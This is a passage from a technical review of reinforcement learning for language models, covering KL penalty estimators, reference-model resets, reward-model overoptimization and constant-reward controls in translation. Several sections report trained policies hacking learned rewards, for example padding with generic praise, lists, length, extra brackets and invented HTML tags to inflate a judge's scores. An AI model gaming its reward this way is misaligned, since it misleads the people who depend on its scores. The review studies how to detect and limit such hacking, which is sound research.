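Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so a higher value suggests less natural writing. The unpenalised models had learned to write generic praise such as "worth watching", whatever the review was about. Human raters found their text more positive (4.36 against 3.58 with the penalty) but less coherent (3.16 against 3.46). Judged on reward alone, removing the penalty would look like by far the best choice in the table. Removing it also made the outcome less predictable, with a spread between runs about five times that of the 0.1 target. The results for targets of 0.05 and 0.1 differ by less than the spread between runs.

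### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so trainers estimate it from the responses the policy has just written. For each token, let u = π_ref/π be the probability that the reference model gives the token divided by the probability that the policy gives it. The two usual estimators, which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare in detail, are

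K1 = −log u and K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. K3 adds u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. This term averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, since Σ π·(π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so both estimators equal the KL divergence on average. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single token.

K3 is popular because it usually varies less than K1. In the earlier example, suppose the policy has been trained until it gives the two answers equally often. K1 is −0.59 for the worse answer and 1.61 for the better one, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true divergence, but the standard deviation is 1.10 for K1 and 0.30 for K3. When the policy is far from the reference model, K3 varies more. If the policy gives the worse answer only 1% of the time, K3 on that answer is 84.5, because the reference model still gives it probability 0.9. The standard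 deviation is then 8.3 for K3 and 0.68 for K1.

### Reward or loss

An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong update. Changing the weights changes both the value of the estimate for a given response and how often the policy writes that response. By the product rule, the gradient of the average estimate K is

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K∇log π].

PPO pipelines for learned rewards traditionally subtract βK from the reward and treat K as a constant, so the penalty contributes only the E[K∇log π] term to the gradient. GRPO made it common to add βK to the loss instead. The software then differentiates K itself but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so the penalty contributes only the E[∇K] term.

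Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty in expectation, whatever the value of β. The reference model is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log π, which averages zero for the same reason that a reward baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Putting K1 in the reward gives exactly the right expected gradient, because the term it leaves out is the average of ∇K1, which is zero.

K3 in the loss has a different gradient, (1 − u)∇log π. Its average at each token is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. The forward KL is large when the policy rarely produces tokens that the reference model often produces, whereas the usual KL is large when the policy produces tokens that are rare under the reference model. K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

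The two-answer example gives numerical values for the four combinations. It has one weight, the log-odds of the worse answer, and the reference model prefers that answer. A positive value in the middle columns means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| Combination | Average pull when the policy gives the worse answer 50% of the time | Average pull when it does so 1% of the time | Training in the experiments of Shah and colleagues |
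|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward (exact) | 0.55 | 0.07 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in reward | 0.15 | −0.82 | Collapse |
| K3 in loss | 0.40 | 0.89 | Stable |

The negative number is alarming because it means the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. When a policy that has almost stopped producing the worse answer does produce it, K3 is 84.5. The trainer subtracts β times that value from the reward, and the update makes the answer even rarer. In this example, the number becomes negative once the probability of the worse answer falls below about 0.27.

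*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) analyses another estimator, K2 = ½(log u)². Its average is not the KL divergence, but the paper proves that its gradient in the loss is correct for the divergence at a single token when the responses come from the current policy. The paper therefore uses K2 for the gradient and K3 for the reported value. Unlike K2 in the loss, K1 in the reward also accounts for how an early token changes the divergence at later tokens, so the two can train differently on long responses.

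### The four combinations in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used REINFORCE with five responses per prompt, sampled from the current policy. Each response's baseline was the average reward of the other four.

With K3 in the reward, training collapsed completely or partially at every β for both models. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper lists it as unstable at 0.1 in one place and stable in another. The team suggests that the zero-average term adds variance. If so, instability should get worse as β grows, but Llama was unstable at 0.05 and not at 0.1. Chance differences between runs may have decided which ones failed.

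Both stable combinations did better with lower β. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen with K1 in the reward outperformed Qwen with K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative improvements, so 19% could mean a score of 59.5 instead of 50. For Llama, the advantage of K1 in the reward was larger in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%). The scores average 32 answers per question over three seeds "on the final evaluations", which seems to refer to evaluation seeds rather than repeated training.

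The comparison supports using K1 in the reward, but it may exaggerate the advantage. As the table shows, the same β does not hold both methods equally close to the reference model, and the team measured a lower forward KL from that model with K3 in the loss. Lower β helped both methods, and 0.05 was the lowest positive value tested, so K3 in the loss might have matched K1 in the reward at 0.01.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the gradient error itself causes harm. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, which restores the correct gradient. (In the table, the two K3 rows add up to the K1-in-reward row.) Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with K1 in both places and with K3 in both places. Both versions performed similarly to K1 in the reward alone and better than K3 in the loss alone. K3 in the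 reward had wrecked training when used alone, but it was harmless once K3 in the loss supplied the missing term.

Much large-scale training is asynchronous, meaning some processors generate responses with weights that are several updates old while others update the model. In this setting, none of the four combinations (K1 or K3, in the reward or the loss) has the correct gradient. The team trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown number puzzles for up to 350 steps, with weights up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and β = 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics.

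The KL penalty did not always help when the responses were fresh. On a code-reasoning task where the model predicts a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, Qwen3-4B did best without the penalty. The team tested only one penalty strength there, β = 0.1, so a weaker penalty might have done as well as none.

### The argument over dropping the penalty

The DAPO team argues for dropping the KL penalty when training models for long reasoning, and doing so also saves the memory that the reference model would occupy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They cite recent models, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo, that were trained without it on tasks with rule-based rewards. They consider leaving it out riskier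 when a reward model or a language-model judge does the scoring, because the policy can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes (reward hacking).

Even then, the penalty gives only limited protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that it limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. This limit keeps exploitation rare only if the reference model rarely exploits the scorer and the divergence stays very small. If the reference model produces an exploit in 0.1% of its responses, a policy one nat away can produce it in up to about 22% of them, and a policy 0.1 nats away in up to almost 4%.

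*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, makes the most detailed case for keeping the penalty on checkable tasks. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following for about 16,000 processor-hours, roughly 760 times as many as in the small study described earlier. They used K3 in the loss with β = 0.0001. In their view, the argument for dropping the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so they saw value in staying near it.

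Part of their evidence concerns entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In plain GRPO without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low, leaving little variety for the algorithm to learn from. Adding the penalty slowed the fall, as did DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus. The penalty is therefore one of several remedies, and the entropy curves do not establish that it gives the best final accuracy. The team used the penalty together with DAPO's clipping.

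The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its starting model was similar, a 7-billion-parameter model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to the starting model. The Skywork team also used K3 in the loss, but with β = 0.001, ten times NVIDIA's value. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the original model had fallen almost to zero, and scores on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. The use of K3 in the loss may have contributed, because it can pull much harder than the intended penalty when the policy rarely produces some outputs that are common from the reference model (0.89 against 0.07 in the example above).

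### Replacing the reference model during training

The NVIDIA recipe also differed from Skywork's in what the penalty measured distance from. The team reported that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on and leave the policy with smaller and smaller updates. From time to time they therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. (The value of the loss is a poor guide to this problem. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss is often close to zero and even a tiny penalty can dominate it. The sizes of the two gradients would be more informative.)

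If each stage ran to its optimum, resets would have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The first stage would end at a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second would end at one proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/β), which is the optimum of a single run with half the β. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, the better answer's probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.45 after the first stage, 0.86 after the second and 0.98 after the third. Real stages stop well before the optimum, so resets and a smaller β can lead to different policies.

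Ackermann and colleagues argue that they do differ when the reward is learned. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that resets led to flatter regions, where a small change in the weights barely changes the reward. The reward model was also more accurate in these regions. Their explanation is that a sharp peak in the learned reward often reflects an error, since similar responses should get similar scores. The experiments support this idea better than the proof does, because the proof assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

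*Scaling Up RL* isolates the effect of the reference model less well. Extending the first run with unchanged settings caused programming scores to drop sharply, and training recovered after the team reset the reference model. But each reset also cleared Adam's running averages, and the team often changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt at the same time. Any of these changes might have contributed to the recovery. A better test would restart the optimiser in two otherwise identical runs and replace the reference model in only one.

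### How much does run length explain?

When the reference is the starting model, the penalty begins at zero and grows as the policy moves away from it. A short run can end before a small β noticeably affects training, so a finding that the penalty makes no difference may not hold in a run a hundred times longer. Over a long run, a fixed reference can hold back useful changes, as Skywork's second stage suggests. NVIDIA's combination of a tiny β and occasional resets of the reference makes sense given both effects.

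Other differences matter at least as much, because some unpenalised runs fail quickly. The GPT-2 models that learned to write generic praise had trained for only about 50 rounds of sampling. The asynchronous Countdown runs became unstable within 350 steps, even though a program could check their reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed in small models trained from scratch when the only reward came at the end, and errors increased as training continued. A penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this. It measured distance from the policy that generated the current batch, since these models had no separate reference. This kind of penalty limits how far the policy moves while reusing a batch but does not keep it close to its starting point, and its β is not comparable with the others in this section.

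Whether a run needs a KL penalty seems to depend on how easily the policy can exploit the reward, how old the training responses are and how long the run lasts. No experiment described here varies only the length of the run. A direct test would train the same starting model on the same reward with no penalty, with a penalty toward a fixed reference model, and with a penalty toward a reference model that is reset. It would tune β for the two runs with a penalty and score all three after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates.

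### Comparing methods that use a penalty

Papers that report β should also report the reward values, the typical response length, the estimator, where the penalty is applied and any resets. Defaults differ between software libraries. In veRL, for example, one setting moves the penalty into the reward and another selects K1. Two groups could both report "β = 0.05" while one trains with an exact penalty and the other with no penalty on average.

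The KL divergence a run reaches is more informative than its β. A team can measure it after training by sampling new responses from the final policy and averaging K1 over them. The divergence should be measured from the starting model, even if the reference changed during training, because the logged KL drops to zero each time the reference is reset. It helps to report the figure both per response and per token, since a method that makes responses longer can raise the total without raising the per-token average.

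Each method also needs its own sweep of β. If a new method changes the scale of the advantages and researchers test it at the β they tuned for the old one, the effective penalty also changes, and any gain may come from that. Sweeping four values, including zero, for each of two methods would take eight runs, or about 170 processor-hours at the small study's 21 per run. If the best value is at the edge of the range, as 0.05 was for the stable combinations above, the sweep should extend past it.

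Comparing methods at equal KL helps explain a difference that remains after tuning. The team scores several checkpoints from each run and plots test score against divergence from the starting model. If both methods fall on the same curve, the one with the higher final score has moved further along it, and the other might reach that score with a smaller β or more updates. If one curve is higher at the same divergence, that method has gained more from the same amount of change. With a learned reward, the plotted score must be the gold reward, not the proxy.

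## Errors in learned reward models

Training on a learned reward moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. These errors tend to grow as training goes on, so which of two methods performs better can depend on when training stops, even if both use the same reward model.

### Fitting scores to preferences

Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of responses to a prompt x, where an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, training minimises

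−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never compares scores across prompts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the loss therefore stays the same if a constant C(x), which can differ for each prompt x, is added to the scores. A reward model that gives two responses 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another, fits the data as well as one that gives 1 and 0 on both. Subtracting the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt removes C(x). Subtracting the mean of a batch that spans several prompts does not, so the policy can appear to have answered well merely because a prompt has a high C(x).

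The scores also lack a fixed unit, because the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistent the annotators were. If annotators choose the better response 95% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 2.9 points. If hurried annotators choose it over the same alternative only 73% of the time, the gap is 1.0. When the labels always favour the better response, the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so the scale depends partly on when training stops.

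### Why the errors grow

Developers test a reward model on preference pairs held out from its training data. These pairs resemble the ones the model was trained on, but the policy's responses change as the policy is trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore concludes that good accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough. The reward model also has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation leads the policy to produce.

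Random noise in the scores would reduce the gains from training without reversing them. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance. On average, three quarters of any rise in the proxy reward is a rise in the gold reward. The gold reward would fall only with another kind of error, such as the reward model extending a pattern too far. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

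### The gold-reward experiment

Asking people to rate a policy at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and defined its score as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

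They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

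where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the gain and the second is the loss from errors in the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

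One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the smaller proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it chose a garbled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores vary erratically on single prompts, and their rise and fall is clear only in averages.

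In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because b was smaller while a stayed about the same. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but going through the same data four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

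### What the KL penalty did

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as early stopping would. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The team warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

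They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the learned or gold reward, so comparing methods at equal KL works best when they change the policy in similar ways.

A small KL divergence from the reference model does not guarantee sensible behaviour either. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a total KL budget of 10 to 20 nats, and it became nearly silent. An agent that always follows a course of action the reference model would take one time in 20,000 uses only 9.9 nats. They argue that a model trained to predict human behaviour cannot confidently rule out simple actions in unfamiliar situations, so the agent can adopt those actions with little increase in KL.

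### How the ranking of two methods can reverse

Suppose methods A and B train the same policy against the same reward model, and the gold reward follows R(d) = d(1 − 0.4·log d) for both. They differ only in speed. Method A increases d by 1 every 100 updates and method B by 0.5. (In the PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in a straight line.)

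| Updates | d for A | Gold reward for A | d for B | Gold reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.45 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 800 | 8 | 1.35 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 0.07 | 6 | 1.70 |

A study that stopped after 400 updates would find A better, but one that stopped after 800 would favor B, which overtakes A at about 610 updates. Yet both methods reach the same highest gold reward, 1.79, A after about 450 updates and B after about 900. Doubling B's learning rate might make the two indistinguishable.

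The proxy reward would not show the reversal. In the 2022 experiments, it eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, and A would lead in proxy reward at every stopping point.

### Newer tests of the curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n part with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms.

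Either way, the returns to more data diminish quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The experiment added prompts along with comparisons, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so it does not show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. The team also trained no policy. They selected or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model, which limits the divergence to about 9 nats, while a policy trained with reinforcement learning can diverge much more.

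Best-of-n results can also miss problems that appear in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three ways of fitting a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar best-of-n results, as scored by a larger gold model. When PPO trained a 1-billion-parameter policy against the resulting reward models, two of the three soon led to reward hacking and a falling gold score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-n performance. Reinforcement-learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

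### Changing only the reward model's seed

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much a reward model depends on chance. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, which had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest models trained on Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

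Given the same 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, and gave overly high scores to each other's top responses. During reinforcement learning, agreement between reward models fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Running five training seeds with a single reward model therefore misses part of the variation in results.

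Averaging several reward models helps if their errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results with artificial labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit with human preferences. In best-of-n sampling for Reddit summarization, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five reward models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds.

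No ensemble of reward models removed errors that all its members shared. Reward models for a helpful assistant gave lists higher scores, and after training with them, about 50% of responses were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

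Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the models' scores for one answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may come from differences in C(x), an offset that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect which response a model prefers. Disagreement is better measured by comparing the models' score differences between two responses to the same prompt.

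### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to reward variance, the spread of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, the advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given gain. This bound grows in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller.

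To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with REINFORCE, using the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline. A strong public reward model supplied the gold reward. The proxy reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. Another reward model kept the gold ranking but compressed its scores into a narrower range. The team normalised the scores from all the reward models to a common scale.

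| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

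The squeezed reward raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. In longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Short experiments could therefore be misleading about which reward model is better for longer training.

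Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early rise in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that rise, largely because of the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. Combining variance with accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise with it because the model was too inaccurate.

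Reward scores compressed into a narrow range can act like a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the effect. A fair comparison of reward models therefore requires tuning the learning rate for each one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, explains how a wrong score can even help. In a simple policy with a separate weight for each response, the weight grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the mean reward). Suppose the policy gives a bad response with probability 0.89, a mediocre one with 0.10 and an excellent one with 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean reward is 0.06. The weight of the mediocre response grows at 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044, almost five times as fast as the 0.0094 for the excellent one. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response as 0 stops its weight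 from growing, so the policy no longer shifts towards it instead of the excellent one.

The team developed accuracy measures that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The same mechanism can make partial credit on checkable tasks counterproductive when the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

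### Steering towards regions where the reward is accurate

In a February 2026 study, Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. They use gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the gradient, to steer training away from the sharp peaks that they attribute to reward errors. The trainer computes the gradient g of the loss, shifts the weights by a small amount ε·g, and computes a second gradient g′ on the same responses. It then restores the original weights and updates them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In one mathematics run, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

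The first experiments, on Reddit summaries, tested periodic resets of the reference model, which the team regards as an indirect form of the same thing. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the gold reward, labelled about 278,000 pairs for fitting the proxies, and judged the final summaries against reference summaries:

| Win rate against reference summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
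|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The team also tested whether lowering β would work as well as resets. With Pythia 1B, they kept the reference fixed and divided β by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third, and so on. This schedule beat a constant β but did not match resets. They also compared a run with resets to one with a constant, lower β. The two reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Both results suggest that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The team evaluated explicit gradient regularisation separately.

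For that evaluation they used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the win rate against reference answers was 26.3% before training and 44.2% after training without regularisation. It was 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. With 1.5 billion parameters, the team repeated the whole pipeline three times, including supervised fine-tuning and the reward model:

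| Win rate, 1.5B policy | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Pipeline 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

Repeating the pipeline changed the win rate far more than changing the method did. With the KL penalty alone, it varied by 13.4 points between repeats, while the methods' means differed by at most 2.2. Comparing methods within each repeat removes much of this variation, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. This is encouraging, but three comparisons are few. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the outputs and also labelled the pairs used to fit the reward models, so the evaluation cannot detect errors that the reward models learned from its labels.

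The mathematics experiments avoid this problem, because a program could check the answers even when a language model supplied the training reward. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the policy learned to get undeservedly high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Over three seeds, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy had a true accuracy of 20.7% without regularisation, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points. The advantage of gradient regularisation is much larger than the variation between runs, but it may be overstated because the team did not tune β for these tasks. With a rule-based reward, the same β lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, which suggests that it was too strong there.

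### Checks for a learned reward

A team comparing training methods can fit several reward models from different random seeds and train every method against each one. If it has enough compute to train against only one, it can still score the final responses with a second reward model built on a different pretrained model. The team can also score a few hundred responses from the starting policy to estimate the reward variance, and label preferences between some pairs of those responses to estimate the reward model's accuracy at the start of training.

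The final judge should not share the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged responses with both a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on them. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. A language-model judge may still share the reward model's bias toward lists or length, so it is also useful to have people rate a sample of responses without knowing which method produced each one.

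Many reward models favour long answers, so a team can report the win rate among pairs of similar length alongside the overall rate. If a method wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between responses of similar length, its lead probably depends on writing more, though extra length can be a real improvement when it adds something useful. This check is still needed when training includes a correction for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

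A team that compares methods at equal KL can also plot the judge's score against the number of updates. In the example above, the two plots together would show that A and B had the same peak and differed only in speed. If a curve is still rising at the last checkpoint, the run was too short to show its peak.

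## Constant rewards as a control in machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested whether the reward causes the improvement seen after reinforcement learning. They trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word the model produced, good or bad, the score reached 30.72.

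A constant reward is the simplest control reward. Replacing the original reward with a constant removes only the information about quality and leaves the data, optimiser and sampling unchanged, so any gain that remains must come from something other than that information.

The result was awkward for the field because the gain from a constant reward, 0.4 BLEU, was about as large as the usual gain from reinforcement learning. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) ran each setting at least five times on three translation tasks and found that REINFORCE alone added between 0.2 and 0.4 BLEU points.

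### How a constant reward sharpens a distribution

A constant reward should not change the model on average, for the same reason that a reward baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Choshen and colleagues attribute the gain to what happens in individual updates.

Suppose a model chooses between three words, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It has one adjustable score for each word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, REINFORCE raises the score of the word the model drew by one minus that word's probability, and lowers each other word's score by that word's probability.

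| Word drawn | How often | Change in the scores of A, B and C | Probabilities of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.74, 0.18, 0.07 |
| B | 30% | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 |
| C | 10% | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0.41, 0.28, 0.31 |

Weighted by how often each draw occurs, the changes in each word's score add up to zero. For A, a 0.6 chance of rising by 0.4 exactly offsets a 0.4 chance of falling by 0.6. The most common outcome is therefore a small increase in A's score, while decreases are rarer and larger. After one draw of A, the probability of drawing A again is 0.74, so another increase becomes more likely. The average entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.81 nats after one update, even though each word's average score is unchanged.

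Choshen and colleagues use the term "peakiness effect" for the way probability collects on words that were already likely, whatever reward they earn. A translation model rarely sees the same partial sentence more than a few times in training, so in most contexts it will sample only the words it already gives high probability, and the effect may never be corrected.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes the same tendency in general reinforcement learning. A low reward baseline makes an agent commit to the actions it happens to have tried, while a high one makes it more likely to try others. The difference remains when the baselines are chosen to give updates of equal variance, so variance alone does not explain it. A constant reward of 1 with no baseline is an extreme case of a baseline set too low.

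The optimiser can turn this tendency into a real bias. If gradient clipping shortened all three updates in the table to the length of the shortest, A's score would rise by 0.11 on average instead of staying unchanged, because clipping shrinks the rare corrections most. Choshen and colleagues advise against clipping for a related reason and did not use it during reinforcement learning. They did use Adam, which also damps unusually large gradients and may have had a similar but milder effect.

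### Good words that the model rarely tries

The same reasoning suggests that training with an informative reward will have difficulty raising the probability of a good word if that probability starts low. Choshen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others.

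The target became the most probable token within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, which the team estimated to be the length of a real training run. Learning was this slow even though the reward had no noise and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value for translation models. The team used such a high rate because smaller ones produced no improvement.

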